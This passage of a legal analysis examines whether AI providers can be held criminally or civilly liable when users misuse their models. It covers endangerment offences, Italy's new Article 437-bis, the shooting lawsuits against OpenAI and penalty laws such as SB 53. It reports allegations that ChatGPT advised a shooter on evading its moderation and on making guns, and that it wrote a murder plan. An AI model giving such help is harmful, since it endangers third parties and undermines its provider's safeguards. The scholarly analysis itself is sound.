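The managers in case E released a model after reading that its safeguards had failed. They know of no criminal user and want no crime, so almost none of the offences discussed so far cover them. But they may have exposed other people to danger, which an endangerment offence punishes. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a downstream crime occurred or identify a criminal user, but may have to prove that the danger was real.

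### Concrete and abstract danger

German traffic law has both abstract and concrete endangerment offences. Section 316 of the Criminal Code, an abstract endangerment offence, makes it a crime to drive while too drunk to drive safely, even on an empty road. Section 315c, a concrete endangerment offence, has a higher maximum sentence, but the prosecutor must prove that the driver actually endangered someone's life, health or valuable property. German courts usually look for a near miss in which only luck prevented the harm, such as when a cyclist has to jump into a ditch to avoid a drunk driver.

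An abstract offence is easier to prove, but it covers people who endangered nobody. Legislatures accept this for drunk driving because drunk drivers as a group cause many deaths and are bad judges of their own fitness to drive. For AI, an abstract offence might ban the release of any model above a certain capability level until it has passed specified safety tests. A concrete offence would require proof that releasing the particular model put people in danger.

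### Reckless endangerment in the Model Penal Code

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. If someone knowingly points a gun at another person, the Code presumes both recklessness and danger, whether or not the person holding it thought it was loaded.

The words "may place" suggest that the danger need not be real, but states disagree. Pennsylvania adopted the offence without the presumption about guns, and in *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978) one of its appeals courts held that pointing an unloaded gun was not enough. The offence in Pennsylvania is therefore one of concrete endangerment.

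Section 211.2 covers only danger of death or serious injury. It could apply when an AI helps someone with poisons, bombs or viruses, but not when it helps with ordinary fraud. It is also a minor offence, so a company that risked an epidemic would face the same low maximum penalty as a man who fired a gun at a party.

If two weeks' work would have repaired the safeguards in case E, the benefit to weigh against the danger is having the model two weeks earlier. A provider would argue that the good its model does justifies the risk, but the managers could have released the model later.

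### Attacking and endangering

The philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes attacks from endangerment in "Criminalizing Endangerment" (2005). An attacker aims at harm, so an attack that hurts nobody has failed. Someone who endangers others has a different aim, such as getting home quickly, and is normally relieved if nobody gets hurt.

The distinction affects what a prosecutor should have to prove. A man who shoots at an enemy far out of range has still attacked him, because he intended harm. A careless driver has no such intention, so driving that could not have hurt anyone is not endangerment.

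Complicity suits a helper who joins in someone else's attack. Judge Tally, who sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching the victim, wanted the killers to succeed. The managers of a provider that neglected its safeguards would probably be horrified to learn that a user had poisoned someone. Convicting the provider as an accessory to murder would misdescribe what it did wrong, which was to risk other people's lives without a good enough reason. Endangerment describes that accurately, and its usual fault element is recklessness, which is not enough for complicity in American law. If the managers welcomed the poisoner's business, complicity would be the better description.

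### Danger that depends on a user's choice

A drunk driver can kill a cyclist without anyone else making a decision, but a model's instructions for making a poison cause harm only if a user decides to use the poison. Duff calls the second case indirect endangerment, because the harm will follow only if someone does a further wrong, and he thinks punishing it needs a special justification. Andrew von Hirsch, a legal theorist, goes further in "Extending the Harm Principle" (1996). He argues that it is generally unfair to blame a person for what others may freely choose to do, unless that person has some involvement in the choice, for example by encouraging it.

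A free choice can be likely even if, as Kadish held in his theory of complicity, it is not caused in the way a fire is. Insurers estimate how many of their customers will be burgled without assuming that anything forces burglars to act. The danger of a downstream crime can therefore be real, and Kadish's theory does not rule out indirect endangerment. The remaining question is whether it is fair to hold the provider responsible for that danger.

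Gun laws sometimes hold people responsible for such dangers. Massachusetts requires owners to lock up their guns or fit them with locks. In *Commonwealth v. Runyan* (2010), police found an unlocked rifle under a man's bed after his 18-year-old son had shot at a neighbour's house with an airgun. Nobody had fired the rifle at anyone, but the state's highest court let the prosecution go ahead. In Illinois, Robert Crimo Jr. sponsored his 19-year-old son's application for a firearms permit, even though the son had recently made threats. The son later killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park. In 2023 the father pleaded guilty to seven counts of reckless conduct, an offence that covers endangering others as well as injuring them.

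Neither example closely resembles an AI provider's situation. The Massachusetts law concerns an object made to kill, and Crimo knew his son. Because Crimo pleaded guilty, no appeals court examined the theory. But both men could easily have taken a precaution aimed at the danger. That seems a fair condition for liability, and it separates the managers in case E from a hammer seller, who can't design a hammer to prevent its use as a weapon.

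### People nobody can name

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code refers only to "another person", so a prosecutor should not need to name the person endangered. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway, for example, endangers drivers without knowing who they are. Congress passed a law against tampering with consumer products after poisoned Tylenol capsules killed seven people around Chicago in 1982. That law can likewise apply to someone who poisons a bottle on a shop shelf, even if the shop removes it before anyone buys it.

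The German near-miss test is harder to satisfy, because a court must find that a particular person nearly came to harm at a particular moment. When a company releases a model, the danger is spread over months and over everyone a user might attack, so there may never be a moment when anyone narrowly escapes harm. Italian law has a group of offences better suited to this, called crimes of common danger, which now includes one for AI. These offences protect "public safety", meaning the safety of an indefinite number of people.

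### Italy's Article 437-bis

In Article 24 of its general AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), Italy's Parliament delegated the drafting of new offences to the government. The government had to criminalise failure to adopt security measures for AI systems where that failure causes a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the State.

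The government gave the decree final approval on 4 August 2026. It appeared in the official gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160/2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree inserts Article 437-bis into the Criminal Code, directly after an offence of deliberately failing to install equipment that prevents accidents at work. Much of the early commentary describes the June draft, which differs from the final decree in some respects.

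Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, analyses the draft in detail. The draft covers people who design, train, produce, market or professionally use a "high-risk" AI system, as defined by the EU's AI Act. They commit the offence if a concrete danger results from their omitting necessary human oversight or technical measures suitable for preventing the system from malfunctioning or being altered. The final version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight.

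Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls the chemicals in a city's drinking water, and leaves it open to outsiders. If an inspector discovers this while the plant is running, a prosecutor could charge the people responsible before any attacker finds the weakness. The prosecutor would not need to find a separate duty to act, because the article itself makes the omission a crime. But the danger must be real, so the same flaw in a system still in a warehouse would not be enough for a charge.

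The article also punishes outsiders who alter a high-risk system and so create a concrete danger. The government added this because it thought it illogical to punish a careless operator but not a saboteur.

Omitting safety measures carries one to five years in prison, or two to eight if it endangers the security of the State. Tampering carries two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers the security of the State. The draft had also applied the higher ranges to danger to public safety. If NT+ Diritto's summary of the published decree is right, an omission that endangers the public now carries one to five years, the same as one that endangers a single person.

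The draft covers gross negligence as well as intention, but reduces the sentence for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third. For the basic offence, the range is then eight months to four years and two months. The government took the limit to gross negligence from an Italian law on medical errors. In its report, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), it explained that it wanted to punish only glaring lapses because AI technology changes quickly and national, European and international standards overlap. Rinaldini agrees with the limit but worries that courts could stretch it into liability without real fault.

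Companies are liable too, under a 2001 law that Italian lawyers call "231". The fine is between 600 and 1,000 units. A unit is worth €258 to €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the maximum is about €1.5 million, which is negligible for the largest AI providers. A court can also suspend licences, exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, and ban its advertising, but it can't close the business.

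A company is liable only if one of its managers or staff committed the offence in its interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that saving money on safety checks or launching a product sooner can count as an advantage. The prosecutor does not always need to identify the individual offender. Rinaldini considers this particularly important for AI because so many teams and suppliers share the work. An English prosecutor, by contrast, normally has to find a senior manager who committed the offence.

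### Does the Italian offence cover misuse?

Article 437-bis probably does not apply to the provider in the five test cases, because its model is not a high-risk system. Under the AI Act, that category mainly covers safety components of regulated products and systems intended for listed uses, such as running critical infrastructure, choosing job applicants or assisting the police. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a user's question about poison does not make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk, however dangerous the answer is. A company that builds the same model into the controls of a power station could be covered. Parliament's instructions referred to AI systems in general, so the limit to high-risk systems was the government's choice.

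Even a high-risk system may help a criminal without malfunctioning. A model that was never trained to refuse works as designed when it correctly answers a poisoner's question. A prosecutor would have a better argument if the provider had trained the model to refuse and the user had got around that training, since the model would then have departed from its intended behaviour. Oddly, a provider that never tried to prevent misuse would therefore be safer from prosecution than one that tried and did it badly.

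The rule on human oversight might avoid this problem. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Rinaldini reads the duty of oversight as separate from the duty to prevent malfunctions, in which case omitting a human check that would have caught a criminal user could be an offence. The government's explanatory report takes a narrower view, linking both duties to alterations in how the system works. NT+ Diritto describes the published offence more simply, as omitting the technical or oversight measures laid down for high-risk systems. If courts read it that way, the offence could cover omitting the measures that the AI Act requires against foreseeable misuse.

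### No safe harbour for compliance

While Parliament was considering the draft, industry representatives objected that complying with the AI Act would not guarantee companies protection from prosecution. A developer could follow every European rule and still be prosecuted because a prosecutor thought some further measure was "suitable" for preventing a malfunction. The draft's civil rules include an article on the relevance of compliance, but the offence has no equivalent.

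In the report published by the Senato della Repubblica, the government responds that the offence is already narrow. It punishes only human omissions that put life, safety or the State in real danger. The gross negligence requirement is meant to ensure that a company's failure to meet a technical standard is not automatically a crime.

This is a reasonable answer for most companies, since one that carefully followed the rules would rarely be grossly negligent. It is less reassuring about intention, because in Italian law a person can act intentionally by recognising that a danger may well result and accepting it. A provider whose own tests reveal a danger that the official standards overlooked might therefore be guilty of the intentional offence even if it met them all. That seems right, because a safe harbour would protect managers who knew the standards were not good enough. But prosecutors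 should have to prove that the managers knew, rather than argue afterwards that a better measure existed.

A company may also face prosecution in Italy for omitting a measure that EU law does not yet require, if the EU has postponed the duty. According to the government's technical analysis, EU proposals to postpone some of the AI Act's obligations were at an advanced stage.

### Proving danger from uplift

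Outside Italy's limited category, a prosecutor would probably try to prove danger by showing uplift. A court would have to decide what to compare the model with, how much uplift is too much, and which date to consider.

The choice of baseline could decide the case. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used the internet alone as the baseline. A provider would rather compare its model with rival models that were already available, because the uplift might then be close to zero. But if five companies released equally dangerous models, each could point to the other four, and none would count as having created any danger. A drunk driver can't escape liability by pointing to other drunk drivers. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models takes a similar approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source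 other than another such model. That is a sensible baseline for a criminal court too, though it is harsh on a company whose model adds nothing to what a free downloadable model already offers.

A threshold has to account for how many people attempt the crime as well as how many succeed. Suppose that, without a model, 400 people a year would try to poison someone and 0.1% of them would succeed. With the model, 500 would try and 0.3% would succeed. The expected number of poisonings would rise by 1.1 a year, from 0.4 to 1.5. A laboratory trial can help estimate the change in the success rate, but not the increase in attempts.

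A large relative increase in the chance of harm can also be a small absolute one. Suppose ten people a year try to make an epidemic virus and each has a one in a million chance of success. A model that quadruples that chance adds only 0.00003 epidemics a year. If an epidemic would kill 10 million people, that is an expected 300 additional deaths a year, far more than in the poisoning example. A court that considered only probability would still disregard the increase. The Model Penal Code's requirement of a "substantial" risk leaves room to consider how bad the harm would be, but a jury would have to rely on numbers that nobody can check.

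The prosecutor must also prove the uplift beyond reasonable doubt. Hong and colleagues' results did not rule out that the models made people less successful. Evidence like that could justify caution before a release, but it should not be enough to convict anyone of creating a concrete danger.

The date matters because uplift changes. It falls when the same information becomes easy to find elsewhere, and rises when users discover new ways round the safeguards. A court should judge fault by what the managers knew when they acted. To decide whether there was a danger, Italian courts use a *prognosi postuma*, a forecast made afterwards, in which the judge estimates how likely harm was at the time of the act. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge should use facts that existed then but came to light only later. Suppose the model's recipe for a nerve agent contained an error that made the product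 harmless, and chemists noticed it a year after the release. A judge who took the error into account would find that the recipe was never dangerous, while one who disregarded it could convict the managers of endangerment even though the product was harmless.

A court can judge a provider that hosts its model by what the provider knew on each day it kept the service running. A court should judge a developer that publishes weights by what the developer knew or could foresee at release, including what users might do with the model in later years.

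### The five cases under endangerment offences

For these cases, suppose the concrete offence is reckless endangerment under section 211.2, and the abstract offence is releasing a model after it fails a legally required safety test.

In case A, if the user's crime killed or seriously injured someone, that is good evidence that the danger was real. It is weaker evidence that the danger was substantial when the company released the model, because one crime among millions of users might have been very hard to foresee. The prosecutor would still need documents or witnesses to prove recklessness. Case B is much the same, since the prosecutor can prove that the model was dangerous without knowing who the user was. In both cases, the abstract offence would depend on whether the model had failed its test, not on the user's crime.

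Concrete endangerment fits Case C better than any of the other structures does. The 99.995% figure was a poor substitute for proof of a particular crime, but a forecast is the right kind of evidence of a danger. If the managers read that about ten of 10,000 suspicious users would probably try to kill someone, and left every account open without a good reason, a jury could find them reckless. The prosecutor would still need a reliable source for the rate and proof that the model made the killings more likely. If the users were planning frauds, section 211.2 would not apply.

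Case D depends on whether anyone was ever in danger. Suppose an employee reads a user's plan to poison a colleague and does nothing. The colleague is in danger until the police step in, and the employee may be guilty even without wanting the poisoning or believing it would happen. But if the user was an undercover officer, nobody was in danger from the plan, and a Pennsylvania court would probably acquit. By contrast, Christopher Arthur's conviction for teaching an FBI informant about explosives did not depend on any real danger.

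In case E, the abstract offence is the easiest to prove. The prosecutor has to show that the law required the test, that the model failed it, and that the managers released the model anyway. The prosecutor doesn't have to measure uplift, because the legislature has already decided which failures are too dangerous. The choice of test is therefore extremely important. If a model failed for giving out instructions that any library has, the managers would be guilty even though they had endangered nobody.

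For the concrete offence, the managers' knowledge is unusually easy to prove, but the danger is harder to prove. The test results show that the model will give help it should refuse. The prosecutor must also prove that the help works, that it adds enough to what people could already find, and that some users were likely to seek it for a crime. An expert could testify about whether the instructions work, and logs from the provider's earlier models might show how often people had asked for similar help. Reliable instructions for a nerve agent might be enough for a conviction, but if the testers obtained only a vague summary of a textbook, the managers would have ignored their own safety policy without endangering anyone.

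## Civil penalties and damages

A provider that has committed no crime may still have to pay damages for the harm its users do, or a civil penalty for neglecting its safeguards. A person who sues for damages must show that the provider's conduct caused them an injury. A public authority that seeks a civil penalty often has to show only that the provider broke a rule, even if nobody was harmed.

Civil penalties and damages don't depend on a user's conviction. In 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury held him liable for the same deaths. The usual civil standard is the balance of probabilities, so a claimant wins by showing that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. If the evidence makes each link between a model's answer and a crime 80% likely, a criminal court should acquit, but a civil claimant may well win because civil courts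 generally consider each link separately rather than multiplying the probabilities together.

### Negligence when someone else commits the crime

A claimant who alleges negligence has to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. The provider will reply that the user caused the injury, but that argument is weaker than it would be in a criminal trial. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely. For example, a landlord who hands out copies of a tenant's key can't blame a burglary entirely on the burglar. Safeguards exist to prevent misuse, so a provider that neglects them is in a similar position when a user misuses the model.

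A negligence claimant doesn't have to prove that the provider wanted the crime or knew about the user, which is a large advantage over the aiding claims that failed against Twitter and Smith & Wesson. But negligence has a stricter causation requirement than complicity. Judge Tally was an accessory even though his victim would very probably have died anyway. A negligence claim normally fails if the user would probably have found the same instructions elsewhere if a careful provider's model had refused to give them.

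Duty is often the hardest element to establish, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

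In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because gunmakers had little control over what happened after a sale. A provider that hosts its model has much more control, since it can refuse requests and monitor or close accounts. A developer that has published a model's weights is closer to the gunmaker, because it has little control over how others use them.

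### The suits against OpenAI

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers. Thirty new suits concerned the February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a user whose account OpenAI had banned without telling the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting. The province is also suing.

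OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a therapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. This argument is strong against claims that OpenAI failed to warn anyone, because a chatbot company does not treat patients and descriptions of gun violence need not identify a victim. It is weaker against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, because supplying an answer is an act rather than a failure to act. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) cites an earlier *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on evading OpenAI's moderation and making 3D-printed guns.

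OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, which helps the company show that it took reasonable care. They could also help the claimants, who can ask why OpenAI kept serving someone its model had refused so many times. OpenAI also says that her use fell by more than 90% after she grew frustrated with a new version of ChatGPT and said she would switch to other AI tools. If another company's model gave her the help that mattered, the claim against OpenAI would fail on causation.

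Other suits concern the shooting at Florida State University. Sutton's (2026) *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* reports that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. OpenAI has denied that it had a duty to warn or could have known the gunman's plan, and has also relied on the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one widow responded that the company can't use free speech to shield its conduct. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports an allegation in a different case that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

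Early rulings have given these claimants some help but little indication of whether they will win. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let most of the claims over a teenager's suicide proceed in 2025, including negligence, but the parties settled in January 2026. The teenager was the user, so the case did not address what happens when a user attacks someone else. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI asked to keep the shooter's chats secret, citing privacy, the continuing police investigation and a federal law on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Corley refused, allowing only narrow redactions, and noted that neither the Canadian police nor any other public body in the province had asked for secrecy. Even a suit that fails can therefore bring out evidence that regulators, prosecutors and other victims can use.

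### Italy's presumption of causation

Causation is especially hard to prove for a claimant who can't see how the provider tested its model. The European Commission proposed EU-wide rules to help such claimants in 2022, then abandoned them in 2025. Italy adopted its own rules in Legislative Decree 160/2026, which also created the offence in Article 437-bis.

Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) sets out the June draft, under which the court presumes that a breach of the EU's AI Act caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. NT+ Diritto confirms that the published decree keeps this presumption. The claimant must still prove the breach and, where the claim requires it, fault.

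If a provider skips safety tests that the AI Act requires and a user then poisons someone with the model's help, the presumption spares the victim's family from having to show that the tests would have led to better safeguards and that those safeguards would have stopped the poisoner. Instead, the provider has to prove that the poisoning would have happened anyway. The criminal offence covers only high-risk systems, but this rule can also apply to a breach of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

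The wording is awkward because damage that "derives" from a breach sounds like damage the breach caused. If courts took the word literally, a claimant would have to prove causation before benefiting from a presumption of causation. They will more likely require some plausible connection, such as a breach that created the kind of risk that led to the injury. Either way, the family would need evidence that the poisoner had used the model.

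The decree helps with that as well. Studio Cataldi's *IA* explains that claimants can ask the court for technical documents and information about how the provider managed risks and supervised the system, and that the court can consider a refusal as evidence. The draft also states that complying with the AI Act does not by itself rule out liability. Claimants can sue the provider's insurer directly, if it has one. Providers may often be uninsured, since an official at Italy's insurance regulator warned in September that insurers can't yet estimate how often advanced AI will cause damage or how much. According to Borsa Italiana, he was also concerned that a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

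From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability also applies to software. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act contributes to the damage. But the product must be defective, and the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, not the purely financial losses of most fraud victims.

### Weil's proposal

Damages can't deter a company from taking a risk so large that it could never pay for the result. To address this, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024) that developers of advanced AI be strictly liable for certain harms, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. When a model causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger disaster it had risked.

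Suppose releasing an AI model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million, but no company could pay $10 trillion, so ordinary damages give the company too little incentive to reduce the risk. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance that a user will release a weaker pathogen that does $10 million of damage. If the court hearing that case would add $1 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected punitive damages before releasing the model are 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the epidemic.

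Weil's proposal requires someone to have suffered a compensable injury before the company pays anything, but bases the amount mostly on a larger harm that didn't happen. It would work best for risks that usually cause smaller accidents first. If the first serious misuse causes an epidemic, the company will have paid nothing beforehand. Weil therefore also proposes compulsory insurance, so that companies pay for such risks in advance through their premiums. This depends on insurers being able to price the risks, which the official at the Italian regulator doubts.

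Weil's proposal would also require American courts to drop their general rule that punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times those damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the suit. Weil's award would charge the company for a risk, not for injuries to strangers, but a court might not accept the distinction. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of an epidemic, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

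### Penalties that need no victim

The recent laws on advanced AI take the simpler approach of imposing duties on the provider and letting a public authority seek a penalty for a breach.

| Law | What triggers a penalty | Must there be harm? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Failing to publish safety documents, report incidents or follow the company's own safety framework, or misleading people about catastrophic risk | No | $1 million per violation |
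| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Breaking a duty or obstructing the regulator, intentionally or negligently | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 | Developing or deploying a system with the aim of encouraging crime, self-harm or harm to others | No | $200,000 for a violation that can't be put right, with daily penalties if it continues |
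| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A violation that causes death, injury or loss of property, or poses an imminent threat to public safety | Yes, or an imminent threat | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most powerful models. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If a company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty even if no one has misused the model. The weakness is that the company writes the framework, so it can lower its risk of a penalty by promising only to "consider" the results of a test instead of promising to hold back any model that fails.

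New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The legislature made those changes in 2026, removing the ban, which would have suited case E very well.

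Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by trying to provoke misuse, and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. The European Commission has had the power to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. To impose a fine, it must show a breach and at least negligence, but not that anyone used the model for a crime.

The Texas law mentions crime but covers few ordinary providers. The Attorney General must prove that the company intended to encourage a crime, much as a prosecutor must for solicitation. The law also protects a company when another person misuses its system, and when the company discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing. The second protection encourages companies to look for problems, but the text does not clearly require a company to fix them to qualify.

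Congress or the courts could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies have to comply with these laws unless they are overridden.

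### SB 1047

California nearly made penalties depend on harm. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Early versions allowed the state to seek penalties for careless practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic and others objected that officials would second-guess precautions that nobody yet knew how to judge, and the legislature narrowed the bill in August 2024. Under the final text, the main penalty required actual harm or an imminent threat, though the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction.

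Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the following month. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a company used a model in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, reversed two of the vetoed bill's choices. It lets the state seek a penalty without an injury or an imminent threat, but the penalty does not depend on whether the developer took reasonable care.

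### Florida's consumer-protection suit

On 1 June 2026, while his criminal investigation was still open, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly for misleading consumers. The ten counts also include negligence and strict liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

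The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings and released a product that encourages violence and self-harm "while falsely assuring users it was safe". The complaint uses the Florida State shooting as an example, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, but the deception claim does not require proof that ChatGPT caused the shooting. The state has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead reasonable consumers and, for a penalty, that the company knew or should have known this, which is a far lower requirement than proving that somebody at OpenAI intended a student to kill people.

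The penalty could be large if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. A hundred thousand violations at $10,000 each would come to $1 billion. Oddly, though, this theory would not cover a company that openly advertised a chatbot with no safeguards, because liability depends on a gap between what a company promises and what it delivers. The state would have to argue instead that selling such a product was unfair. Consumer law also protects customers better than bystanders, and the people killed at Florida State had not relied on anything OpenAI said.

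### Do civil penalties make new crimes unnecessary?

Civil penalties avoid many of the difficulties with criminal offences. A regulator can act before a crime occurs, doesn't have to decide whether a company "intended" something that no employee thought about, and can require the company to fix its safeguards. If the regulator misjudges a new technology, nobody goes to prison. A criminal conviction wouldn't necessarily cost a company more, either. The maximum corporate fine for Italy's new offence is about €1.5 million, while the maximum under the AI Act for providers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million.

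The usual objection to fines is that companies treat them as a business expense. "A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found something similar among parents at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy. A large company might respond differently because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but some AI penalties are very small, as the day-care fine was.

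Suppose an early release is worth $20 million to a company with annual turnover of $10 billion. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would not deter the company even if the penalty were certain. The maximum EU fine would be $300 million, so even a 10% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $30 million, more than the release is worth. The objection is therefore convincing against small fixed penalties but not against civil penalties in general, because legislatures can raise the maximum without creating a crime.

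Shareholders pay a fine, however large, sometimes after the managers responsible have collected their bonuses and left. Personal punishment may be the only way to deter a manager who knowingly accepts a serious risk to other people's lives, and many people would think it deserved. These are reasons to create a narrow criminal offence for such managers, but not to make every missed report or badly written safety document a crime.

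### The five cases under civil liability

In case A the victim has a realistic claim for damages. An American court will generally admit a serious criminal conviction as evidence of the user's crime, and the log records the AI's help. The claimant must still prove that the provider was careless and that better safeguards would probably have prevented the injury. Case B is similar because the claimant doesn't need the user's name. The provider may even be a more attractive defendant there, since there is nobody else to sue. A regulator would be less interested in either crime than in any breach of duty the investigation uncovered.

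In case C nobody can bring a claim, because no victim can be identified. Even if all ten victims came forward, each would have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If the model added four of the ten crimes, as in the earlier example, there is only a 40% chance that it caused any given victim's loss. All ten would lose, and the provider would pay nothing for the four crimes the model added. If the model added six, the chance would be 60%, so all ten could win and the provider would pay for four crimes the model did not add. A court could avoid both results by awarding each victim 40% or 60% of their loss, but few courts do so outside certain medical and industrial cases. A penalty is a better fit, provided that some law required the managers to act on their list of suspicious accounts. SB 53 would not help if the users were planning ordinary frauds, because its duties concern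 catastrophes. A consumer-protection claim might help if the company had told the public that it promptly removed fraudsters.

Damages are rarely available in case D, because the police stopped the user before anyone was injured. The new laws are also unlikely to apply. The incidents that California requires providers to report mostly involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk, so a provider would not normally have to report a thwarted plot against one person. A provider could still face a penalty if it had promised to alert the police to such threats but ignored this one.

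The two kinds of civil liability differ most in Case E. Nobody can claim damages, even under Weil's proposal, until the model contributes to an injury. The Commission could fine the provider immediately if the failed tests revealed a systemic risk that the managers did not adequately mitigate. California could seek a penalty if the release broke the provider's own framework, or if the provider published a misleading account of the test results. Texas could not penalize the provider, because the managers did not aim to encourage crime.

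## Arguments for and against requiring a completed crime

In case E, the managers release a model whose safeguards have failed, and nobody yet knows of any misuse. People may argue that the managers have committed no crime because they harmed nobody, because any harm would be the user's choice, because prosecutors need a clear limit, or because a stricter law would keep useful models from the public. Each argument has a weak premise, and some would support a different law from the one their supporters want.

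### Punishment should answer for harm

One argument for requiring a completed crime is that the state may punish people only for harming others, and a provider whose users commit no crime has harmed nobody. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the fullest modern defence of the first premise. Taken literally, that premise would rule out punishing attempted murder or drunk driving on an empty road, so Feinberg sometimes wrote that an unreasonable risk of harm is enough to justify punishment.

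Husak (1995), in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, warns that this addition could justify almost any law. People who leave school early may be more likely to commit crimes later, but few would want to punish them for leaving. Husak therefore proposes five limits on offences that cover harmless conduct. The harm must be one that it would be a crime to cause deliberately. The conduct must actually make that harm more likely. It must also not be too remote from the harm, as ordering a disguise for a robbery would be. The defendant must be highly culpable with respect to the harm. The fifth limit, which Husak proposes more tentatively, would excuse people who change their minds and undo what they have done.

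A law against the managers' conduct in case E could satisfy most of these limits. Deliberate poisoning is a crime, and the law could require proof of uplift and excuse managers who withdraw the model in time. The culpability limit is harder to satisfy because attempt and similar offences usually require purpose. Husak suggests that selling a gun for profit might be permissible even if the seller consciously disregards the risk that the buyer will commit a crime, though he admits ample doubt about this. The managers have a weaker excuse than the gun seller if they could have repaired the safeguards and earned nearly the same profit a few weeks later.

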